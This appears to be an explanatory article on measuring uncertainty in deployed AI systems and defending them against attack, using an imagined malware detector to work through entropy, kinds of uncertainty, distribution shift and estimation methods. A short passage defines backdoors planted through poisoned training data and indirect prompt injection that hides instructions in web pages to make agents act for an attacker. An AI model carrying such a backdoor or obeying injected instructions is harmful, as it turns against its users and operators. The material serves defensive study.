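# Measuring uncertainty in deployed AI systems and defending them against attack

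## What it means for a deployed AI system to be uncertain or under attack

Uncertainty quantification means measuring how far people can rely on a prediction. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Anyone who deploys an AI system needs both, because the system can be wrong for different reasons. What it predicts may involve chance, it may have learned too little, conditions may have changed since its training, or someone may be trying to fool it.

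Researchers have mostly studied uncertainty and attacks in separate communities. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the same division in aviation and nuclear power, where safety work deals with accidents and security work with people who mean harm. The division is harder for an operator to apply, because a wrong answer can look much the same whether it arose by chance or an attacker caused it.

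### Predictive distributions and entropy

Many AI systems compute a probability for every possible answer before they give one. Together, these probabilities are the model's predictive distribution for that input. A malware detector, which classifies files as harmless or malicious, might give one file a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of being malicious, and another a 50% chance of each.

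Entropy puts a number on how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y, the formula is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign of the total reversed. Its unit is the nat. The 50/50 file has an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, and the 99/1 file has 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats. A distribution with all its probability on one answer has an entropy of zero. An even spread over k answers has the highest entropy, ln k, which is 2.303 nats for ten answers. Entropy rises quickly as a prediction moves away from certainty. At 90/10 it is 0.325 nats, close to half the maximum for two answers.

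Entropy describes only the model's output probabilities, which can be badly wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that an image classifier of the time misclassified, one of them as "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63%.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and outcome. For example, the best possible model of a fair coin toss can still give only the probabilities of heads and tails.

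Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find the two answers equally likely, just as with the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary and learn that it means head. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, anyone who knew the exact probabilities of the outcomes for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes remained possible.

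Total uncertainty in a prediction combines the two kinds. The predictive distribution alone does not separate them, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show with the example of a coin. If the coin's chance of heads, α, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the predicted chance of heads is the average of α over that range, ∫ α dα = 1/2. The predicted chance is also 1/2 for a coin known to be fair. Complete ignorance of the coin's bias and exact knowledge of it therefore lead to the same 50/50 prediction, with the same entropy of 0.693 nats.

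The difference becomes clear once there are data. Suppose that 100 tosses of the unknown coin give 50 heads. The prediction for the next toss stays at 50/50 and its entropy stays at 0.693 nats, but the plausible values of α have shrunk to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly all the remaining doubt about the next toss is aleatoric, so more tosses will hardly improve the prediction. An operator who can tell which kind of uncertainty dominates knows whether collecting more examples is worth the money.

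The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how someone sets up the problem. Two files may have identical headers but behave differently when they run. For a detector that reads only headers, the uncertainty about such files is aleatoric. Adding a record of each file's behaviour may remove that uncertainty, but it increases epistemic uncertainty because the model needs more data to learn from the richer description. Some researchers reject this division, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes a replacement.

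### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, or in their relation to outcomes, between training and use. In the coin example, it would occur if someone swapped the coin after the hundredth toss or if a third outcome became possible. The estimate of 0.4 to 0.6, which was sound for the old coin, may be worthless after the change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that such a sudden change undermines the assessment of uncertainty as well as the prediction.

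A shift can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a new version of a popular office program can change what harmless files look like overnight. Malware researchers usually use the term "concept drift", which *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with language models, defines as change over time in the distribution of the target data.

### Four kinds of attack

Much of the vocabulary for attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private data or slow a system down, which have less to do with whether an answer is right.

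An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. In an early example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce, replacing a single "this" with "that" in a hostile film review changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The attacker typically needs access both during training, to plant the behaviour, and during use, to present the trigger. Because the trigger is rare in normal operation, a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests.

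An AI agent is a program that takes actions such as browsing the web or running commands, usually under the direction of a language model. In a prompt injection attack on an agent, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act for the attacker. The attack works because the model receives the application's instructions and the untrusted material joined together. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that a user types in. Their taxonomy is still changing. Hamin (2026) drafted a successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in November 2026. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents and invites comments until 18 December.

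### Chance and an opponent

Measuring uncertainty and defending against attack both involve judging when to rely on a system's output. They differ in the source of the errors, since an attacker, unlike noise, can choose when to cause them.

Security researchers distinguished attack from random failure well before modern AI. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discussed the protocols by which computers identify their users. These may involve only two to five messages, yet people were still finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent could alter messages at will. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts a computer under such attack with "Murphy's computer", the ordinary machine on which things go wrong at random.

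Standard testing suits systems that face accidental failures rather than deliberate attacks. A developer draws test inputs from the same source as the training inputs, counts the mistakes and reports the average. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that an attacker breaks both assumptions behind that average. The inputs no longer come from the training distribution, because the attacker picks unusual ones. They are also no longer independent of each other, because an attacker who finds an input that causes a mistake can send it repeatedly.

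The difference is easy to write down. Let f be the model, x an input, y the true answer and L the loss, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Then

ordinary error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

error under attack = E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]

where E is the average over inputs and the maximum runs over every version x′ of the input that the attacker is able to make. (What the attacker is able to make is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford.) Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain what follows for testing. A few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are often enough to estimate an average. The second quantity requires the worst version of each input, which testers can usually only approximate by attacking the system themselves.

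Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An operator concerned only with accidents may be able to accept that risk. But Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. An average error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a system performs under attack. Conversely, a safeguard that attackers can bypass may still reduce accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues recommend judging it separately against accidents and attacks.

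In a deployed system, uncertainty and attacks occur together. Vassilev and colleagues describe an older case involving a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake sites that criminals use to collect passwords. Human analysts reviewed the inputs the detector was uncertain about. Among 4,600 of these, researchers identified 100 deliberate evasions (about 2%), which attackers had made with fairly simple image edits. The count excludes any evasions that the detector classified confidently, because the analysts never saw them.

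### An imagined malware detector

The worked examples use a hypothetical malware detector with illustrative numbers. It screens 10,000 files a day for three years, and 100 of each day's files are malicious. Over 1,095 days it screens 10.95 million files, of which 109,500 are malicious. An accidental fault with a one-in-a-million chance per file would occur about eleven times, but an attacker who discovered how to trigger the same fault could do so with every file they sent.

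Malware detection is a good example because it combines several difficulties. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) list evolving threats, limited labelling budgets and uncertain predictions, and test their detector on Android data that require stable performance over several years.

The labels are noisy. Researchers often take them from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with around 70 antivirus products and reports how many flag it. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android samples, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 products flag. Some products flag files more readily than others, so researchers have to decide how many flags make a file malicious. Strong agreement is uncommon, and only a small fraction of the malware samples in *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware over time, reach it.

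To deal with this, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, waited at least 30 days after first submission to re-scan files that looked harmless, and kept those that no product flagged. They called a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and discarded the files in between. On test files chosen this way, their baseline classifier caught 94.48% of the malware while raising false alarms on 1% of the harmless files. A deployed detector cannot discard the doubtful files, so its results would probably be worse.

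Even with those rates unchanged, an alarm would be less reliable in use because malicious files would be rarer. Half of the test files were malicious, compared with one in a hundred of the files the imagined detector receives. It would catch about 94 of the day's 100 malicious files and raise 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged file would therefore have about a 49% chance of being malicious, an entropy of 0.693 nats. In the balanced test set, that chance would be about 99%, an entropy of about 0.058 nats.

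A malware classifier can perform worse on unfamiliar files, and worse still on evasive ones. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families (groups of related malware) absent from the training data, and on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. Their main measure was PR AUC, which summarises how well a detector finds malware without raising false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the files that antivirus products had initially missed.

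Part of that last drop occurred because PR AUC falls as malware gets rarer, and malware made up only 2% of the files in that test. Rarity doesn't fully explain the drop, because the score held up far better in the test on new families, where malware made up under 1% of the files. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, gives the chance that a random malicious file scores as more suspicious than a random harmless one. It fell from 0.997 to 0.954 on the files that had slipped through, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%.

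Those 6,315 files had got past commercial antivirus products, but nobody had adjusted them to beat this particular classifier, as a determined opponent would. According to *Trident*, malware developers often test early versions of their files against public detection tools and revise them until nothing flags them, so a detector that isn't retrained gradually gets worse.

The problem gets harder over time. Joyce and colleagues' ordinary test files come from the 12 weeks after the training period, but the imagined detector has to work for 156 weeks. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

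The operator first lists everything that makes the detector's answers uncertain, then estimates that uncertainty, splits it into noise and ignorance, and checks whether the split is reliable. The operator then works on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, and on rules for referral, which means passing a case to a person or another system instead of answering it. Language models and agents need some methods of their own. After that, the operator describes the likely attacker, tests defences against an attacker who adapts, and sets up prevention and detection, including protection against injected instructions. The operator monitors and retrains the system for as long as it runs, and begins recovery when an attack gets through.

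## Listing every source of uncertainty

An operator draws up the inventory by following one file from its origin to the detector's decision and noting what could make the answer wrong at each stage. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach, drawing on "total survey error", a framework statisticians use to trace a survey's errors from its design to its published figures. For each source, the operator also needs to record a sign that would reveal it and a remedy that would reduce it.

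### Noise and gaps in the data

Measurement noise is error in the recorded inputs. For example, a malware detector may rely on a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a file and logs its behaviour, and the same file may behave differently on two runs. Repeating the measurement reveals the noise, and averaging several runs or using a better instrument reduces it. Collecting more files with the same sandbox does not make the next file's log more reliable.

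Ambiguous labels show up as disagreement between labellers, as with the file that 34 of 72 antivirus products flagged. More opinions, or a second scan some weeks later, will correct many careless or premature labels. Neither will settle whether a program that bombards its user with advertisements counts as malicious, so the operator has to write a rule for such cases.

When a model lacks a relevant feature, its uncertainty stays high however many examples the operator adds. This can happen to a detector that reads only headers and has no record of behaviour. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, suggest looking for omitted variables whenever aleatoric uncertainty outweighs the rest. Recording the missing feature remedies the problem, but it also spreads the same examples over a larger space and leaves more of that space empty, as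 *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates.

Training data are too scarce if models trained on different samples give different answers, or if the error on new files is still falling as the training set grows. The usual remedy is more data, but the data have to come from the region where the predictions are uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Inputs come from two regions, and all the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on region 0. The entropy of a prediction for region 1 therefore starts at 0.693 nats and stays there after a million more examples from region 0, but a single label from region 1 reduces it to zero.

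Young also shows that if only a small share of the training data comes from the region that matters, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. For example, if one in every 10,000 files the detector receives uses an unfamiliar format, the operator would wait about 50 days to collect 50 examples, but might get them from a specialist collection in an afternoon.

### Limits of the model and its training

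Some model families cannot represent the true probabilities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) demonstrates this on an artificial problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the two classes. A logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted however much data it received. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units also remained too uncertain, even with 20,000 training examples. Because more data did not remove the excess uncertainty, an observer would have mistaken it for noise, but wider networks did remove it.

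A useful test is therefore to enlarge the model and see whether the apparent noise shrinks. The test needs plenty of data, because with only 200 examples the widest networks in the same experiment became overconfident, and a network of intermediate width came closest to the truth. Alamri and colleagues also found that adding data to an overconfident network made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth, so an operator who judges a remedy by whether stated uncertainty falls could reject one that works.

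Comparing several models of the same kind will not reveal that all of them are too simple to capture the true function. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper that uses ensembles, points out that the disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reflect this limitation.

A sufficiently flexible model can still be systematically wrong, because training usually includes regularisation, which adds penalties that favour simple functions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on artificial data that included a region where the true function was hard to learn but the noise was close to zero. The ensemble failed to learn the function there, its noise estimate was high, and its members disagreed little. Weaker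 regularisation or longer training might have helped, but the ensemble's estimates suggested that the cause was noisy data.

Randomness in training is easier to find. Training usually starts from random settings and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The operator can retrain the detector several times and count the files whose verdict changes. Averaging the models' predictions reduces the effect but requires running all of them. Jiménez and colleagues note that this uncertainty remains even with infinite data.

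### Changes and faults in use

Distribution shift can be a change in the inputs, such as a rise in the share of files in a new format. The operator can detect this without knowing which files are malicious. It can also be a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which is harder to detect because the files may look the same while the error rate rises. Detecting this change requires fresh labels, and correcting for it requires retraining on recent examples.

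Other faults lie in the software around the model. An update to the program that extracts features might fill one field with zeros, or late labels might leave new malware marked as harmless. Such faults often begin abruptly, on the day of a software release, and the same file may score differently in the live system and on the developer's machine. Developers can correct them by repairing the software and running the affected files again. Gruber and colleagues treat changes in how data are produced as a separate source of uncertainty, which they say research on measuring uncertainty has largely ignored.

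### Adding the sources together

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, combine most of these sources in one quantity. Their starting point is that limited data leave many functions plausible as the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Posterior risk is the loss to expect from the deployed model, averaged over those functions according to how plausible each one is. For an input x it is

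total uncertainty = E_F[ E_Y[ L(â(x), Y) ] ]

where F is a plausible function, Y an outcome that F could produce, â(x) the deployed model's prediction and L the loss. For a large class of losses, the total splits into three parts:

total uncertainty = E_F[ noise under F ] + E_F[ D(a_F(x), ā(x)) ] + D(ā(x), â(x))

Here a_F(x) is the best prediction if F is the true function, ā(x) is the average of those best predictions, and D is a distance measure that matches the loss. The noise part is the aleatoric uncertainty. The next part is the spread of the plausible functions, and the last is the "deployment gap" between the model's prediction and the best prediction the data allow. The spread and the gap together make up the epistemic uncertainty.

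With squared loss, D is the squared difference. The error Y − â(x) is the sum of three pieces: Y − a_F(x), a_F(x) − ā(x) and ā(x) − â(x). When this sum is squared, the products of different pieces average to zero because Y varies around a_F(x) and a_F(x) varies around ā(x). The average squared error is therefore the variance of the noise, plus the variance of the plausible functions, plus the square of the gap between ā(x) and â(x).

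Suppose a companion to the malware detector predicts how many minutes an analyst will need to examine a file. The noise has a variance of 4. For this file, the plausible functions' predictions have a mean of 10 minutes and a variance of 1, and the deployed model predicts 12 minutes. Total uncertainty is 4 + 1 + (10 − 12)² = 9, equivalent to a typical error of 3 minutes. A method that counts only the first two terms gives 5, or a typical error of about 2.2 minutes.

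Jiménez and colleagues show that when a model learns the noise level from its own errors, systematic error ends up in the noise estimate. If the 2-minute offset also affected the training examples, the model would estimate the noise at about 8.

| What the method reports | Noise | Spread | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Noise and spread only | 4 | 1 | not counted | 5 |
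| Spread, with noise learned from the model's own errors | 8 | 1 | hidden in the noise | 9 |

The last total is correct, but it would mislead the operator about how to reduce the uncertainty. An operator who sees noise of 8 will probably accept it or look for new features, although correcting the model would remove 4 of the 9 without any new data.

Wizgall and colleagues explain why they don't use a simpler definition. Spread alone can be small for a model that is badly wrong. Some researchers measure how much worse the model does than the best prediction under the one true function, but this difference can be zero by luck. If the true average for this file happened to be 12 minutes, the model would have no excess error, but the operator could not have known that from the data.

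Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reached an equivalent decomposition, in which the epistemic part is the expected "regret", the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. Operators can't measure either version directly, because calculating posterior risk exactly requires the correct probabilities of all the plausible functions, which nobody has for real data. To obtain these probabilities, Wizgall and colleagues had to generate artificial outcomes for 13 real datasets. They found that most existing methods follow the spread more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty.

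An unfamiliar input normally increases the spread, because few examples constrain the functions there. But after a change like the swapped coin, all three parts may be wrong.

### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers argued about the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty before machine learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) let the modeller decide. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. This applies even to a coin toss, since someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that "aleatoric" covers both randomness that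 a richer model could explain and randomness built into the underlying theory.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, which is a problem beyond the movable boundary between the two. A calculation by Alamri and colleagues shows how the definitions can conflict. One person thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Another is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but doesn't know which. Both predict 50/50. If epistemic uncertainty means the number of possibilities still open, the first person has more of it. But the standard measure, which is based on how far the possible predictions lie from their average, gives the first person 0.19 nats and the second 0.69.

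Young's two regions show another contradiction. The standard measure classes all 0.693 nats as epistemic, but epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and here it never does. Young resolves this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

Jiménez and colleagues argue instead that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. A model has no access to the true relation between inputs and outputs, so it cannot estimate the systematic error in its predictions.

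Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, want a third category, "domain uncertainty", for doubt about whether an input belongs to the kind the model learned from. They would model inputs and outcomes together:

p(x, y | data) = p(x | data) × p(y | x, data)

The factor p(x | data) is low for an unfamiliar input, whatever the model predicts about it. In one experiment, an ensemble of five image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles also received pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to produce high entropy, but the classifiers did not consistently disagree more about them than about ordinary photographs. Disagreement among five models also cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.609 nats, however strange the input. This is good evidence against relying on an ensemble's disagreement to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but weaker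 evidence against the concept of epistemic uncertainty, which the ensemble only estimates.

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that the division is always relative to a stated set-up, which specifies whether the data, features or model family may change. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas or unstated assumptions.

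The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that the same uncertainty can change category when the set-up changes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects mainly that researchers use two words for at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how much more data would help, how well the model performs and how variable the outcomes are. An operator can largely meet this objection by writing next to each entry which parts of the set-up are allowed to change. For example, a colleague can check whether an uncertainty is "irreducible with the current features".

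Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argued that the division is useful in practice because shared ignorance makes errors occur together. Suppose each of the 100 malicious files that arrive in a day has a 6% chance of getting past the detector. If the misses are independent, about six files get through on an average day, and more than 15 get through on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the 6% is instead the chance that the detector has a blind spot covering all of that day's malware, it will miss either all 100 files or none. The average is still six, but the operator needs to prepare very differently.

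### What no inventory can quantify

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where known odds or a record of similar cases supply the probabilities, from uncertainty, where no such basis exists. The detector's miss rate on established malware families is a risk in this sense. The chance that someone will invent a new way to hide malicious code next year is an uncertainty, because there is no set of similar years from which to estimate it.

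*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty about quantities inside an analyst's frame and uncertainty about what the frame leaves out. Posterior risk covers only the first kind, because it averages over the functions that someone considered possible. A possibility nobody included adds nothing to the total. An ensemble has the same limitation, and all its members may be confidently wrong about something entirely new.

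Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a rational person's choices reveal a probability for any event, including one without precedent. An operator could therefore put the chance of a new hiding technique at 20% a year. That number may be useful for setting a budget, but three years of operation would give almost no evidence of whether it was right.

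For possibilities of this kind, the inventory can still record the assumptions behind its numbers and what would contradict them. For example, an entry for the imagined detector might list the assumption that the feature extractor reads the whole file, and note that a file running code the extractor did not read would contradict it.

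## Estimating uncertainty and splitting it into noise and ignorance

To quantify the other entries in the inventory, the operator usually needs a method that produces several plausible predictions for the same file and a formula that summarises them. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) survey these methods and formulas and treat them as separate choices, because the standard formulas work on any set of predictions, whatever method produced it.

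A single predictive distribution is not enough to separate noise from ignorance. The coin example showed this for a choice between two answers, and *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves it for numerical predictions. Suppose a model predicts a bell curve with variance s². For any number a between 0 and s², an uncertain true value with variance a, plus noise with variance s² − a, gives exactly the same curve. A variance of 6 could be 5 parts noise and 1 part ignorance, or the reverse. To tell which split is right, the operator needs more models, an assumption about the model's weights, a measure of distance from the training data, or extra training targets.

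### Splitting entropy for classification

Suppose M models, the members of an ensemble, each give probabilities p₁, …, p_M for one file, and p̄ is their average. The standard split is

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric part = (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

epistemic part = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The entropy of each member's prediction is its estimate of the noise, so the aleatoric part is the average of these entropies. The epistemic part, called mutual information, is how much someone would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which member was right. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

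*JUCAL* describes two cases that show the difference. In the first, every member gives a file a 50% chance of being malicious. The average prediction is also 50%, so the total entropy and each member's entropy are both 0.693 nats, and the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. In the second, half the members give the file a 99% chance and half give it 1%. The average is still 50% and the total entropy is still 0.693 nats, but each member's entropy is only 0.056 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats.

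| Members' probabilities that the file is malicious | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 99%, half 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% | 0.611 | 0.561 | 0.050 |

The last row shows a known weakness of the formula. The five members range from undecided to fairly sure, but the formula attributes only 0.050 nats to their disagreement because each member is also unsure. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), between pairs of members' distributions. This gives 0.11 nats for the last row, about twice as much.

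The pairwise measure has no upper limit, which is a problem of its own. When the members of the evenly split ensemble become 99.99% sure instead of 99%, the measure rises from 2.25 to 4.60 nats, while mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.692. A bounded version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this, but Gillis and Trappenberg note that it still needs systematic testing. The entropy split remains the default.

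### Splitting variance for regression

When the model predicts a number, each member gives a prediction μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². With μ̄ as the average prediction, the split becomes

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose five members predict that an analyst will need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 minutes to examine a file, with noise variances of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The aleatoric part is the average noise variance, 20/5 = 4. The predictions differ from their average of 10 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the epistemic part is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The total variance is 6, and its square root gives a typical error of about 2.4 minutes. Timing more analysts on similar files could reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

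Nobody tells the members what the noise variance is. They usually learn it by minimising

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

Raising σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term in the loss. It also reduces the error's influence on μ, which is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². An example with a predicted variance of 9 therefore has a ninth of the influence of an equally wrong example with a variance of 1. As a result, training can neglect the examples that the model fits worst and treat their errors as noise. Reweighting the examples reduces this effect.

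### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed deep ensembles, which researchers still use as the standard of comparison. The operator trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. In deployment, the operator runs every network on each file, averages their probabilities, and splits the uncertainty into noise and ignorance. Five networks is a common choice, and each additional one tends to help less.

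Different starting weights lead training to different solutions, which fit the training data about equally well but can extrapolate differently. Disagreement between the models therefore tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, though not always, as the experiment with house numbers showed. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from several benchmarks that deep ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual models are well calibrated, and that some of it comes from doing five times as much training.

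An ensemble captures noise and the randomness of training, but only part of the uncertainty from limited data, because all its members learn from the same training data. It also misses errors that all its members share, as do the methods below.

A five-member ensemble for the imagined detector runs 50,000 file evaluations a day instead of 10,000. If the operator retrains every week for three years, the ensemble requires 780 training runs instead of 156. That may be impossible for a large network, though it may take little compute for a small one.

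Five predictions also give only a rough measure of spread. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) compares methods for networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. It puts the sampling error of the standard deviation at about 35% for five members and 16% for 20 predictions.

Several methods try to get an ensemble from a single training run. One saves copies of the network at different stages of training, but the copies usually stay close to the same solution. Another, BatchEnsemble, gives each member its own small modification of shared weights. Gillis and Trappenberg report that its members are nearly identical, so the ensemble behaves more like one model and detects unfamiliar inputs poorly.

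### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, they leave it on. The operator runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the predictions as an ensemble.

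This method requires one training run and one stored model, but 20 passes through the model per file, or 200,000 a day for the detector. The operator can change the number of passes at any time. More passes reduce sampling error but take more computation.

The method captures noise and some of the uncertainty in the weights. But all the passes are variations on one trained solution, so they resemble each other more than separately trained networks do, and they tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The result also depends on the dropout rate, which controls both how strongly training favours simple functions and how widely the predictions spread, but is not itself a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used rates of 0.2 for image classifiers and 0.1 for language models in its comparison.

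### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained model and estimates how far the weights could move before the model fitted the training data noticeably worse. If the training loss rises steeply around the trained weights, the data determine them well, but if it is nearly flat, many other values would have done almost as well. The method measures the curvature of the loss and uses its inverse as the variance of a bell curve of plausible weights.

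We can do this calculation for the coin that landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, where the only weight is α, the chance of heads. The curvature at the best value, α = 0.5, is 100/(0.5 × 0.5) = 400. The variance is its inverse, 1/400, and the standard deviation is 0.05. Two standard deviations either side of 0.5 gives plausible values from about 0.4 to 0.6, as before.

A large network has too many weights for a full calculation, and most operators apply the method to the last layer only. For a file x, this layer multiplies a list of features φ(x) by its weights to get a score m, the logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious. If the weights have covariance Σ, the score has variance v = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). A common approximation then reduces the confidence accordingly:

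probability ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

A score of 4.6 normally corresponds to a probability of 99%. The probability falls to 89% when v = 10 and to 67% when v = 100.

The operator needs the weights and the training data but does not have to retrain, and each file requires only one evaluation. The estimate covers uncertainty in the last layer but not in the features, so v stays small if the network maps a new kind of file to familiar features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the last-layer version about the same as or worse than a plain network's confidence score at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Even the curvature can take a lot of computation. *Evidential Transformation Network* used a detailed approximation on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, but used a cruder one on the much larger ImageNet because resources were limited.

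### Distance-aware networks

An ordinary network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that to estimate uncertainty well, a model must measure how far an input is from the training examples. Its method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), makes two changes to a network.

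The first limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In a suitable architecture, this keeps distances roughly intact:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

Here h(x) is the network's internal description of x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents the network from giving two very different files the same description. The second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. The variance then lowers the confidence as it does in the Laplace approximation.

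SNGP needs one training run with the modified design and one evaluation per file. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) found SNGP's uncertainty estimates competitive with a deep ensemble's in the original tests on images and on requests to a conversational system. Related methods measure how dense the training examples are near an input's features.

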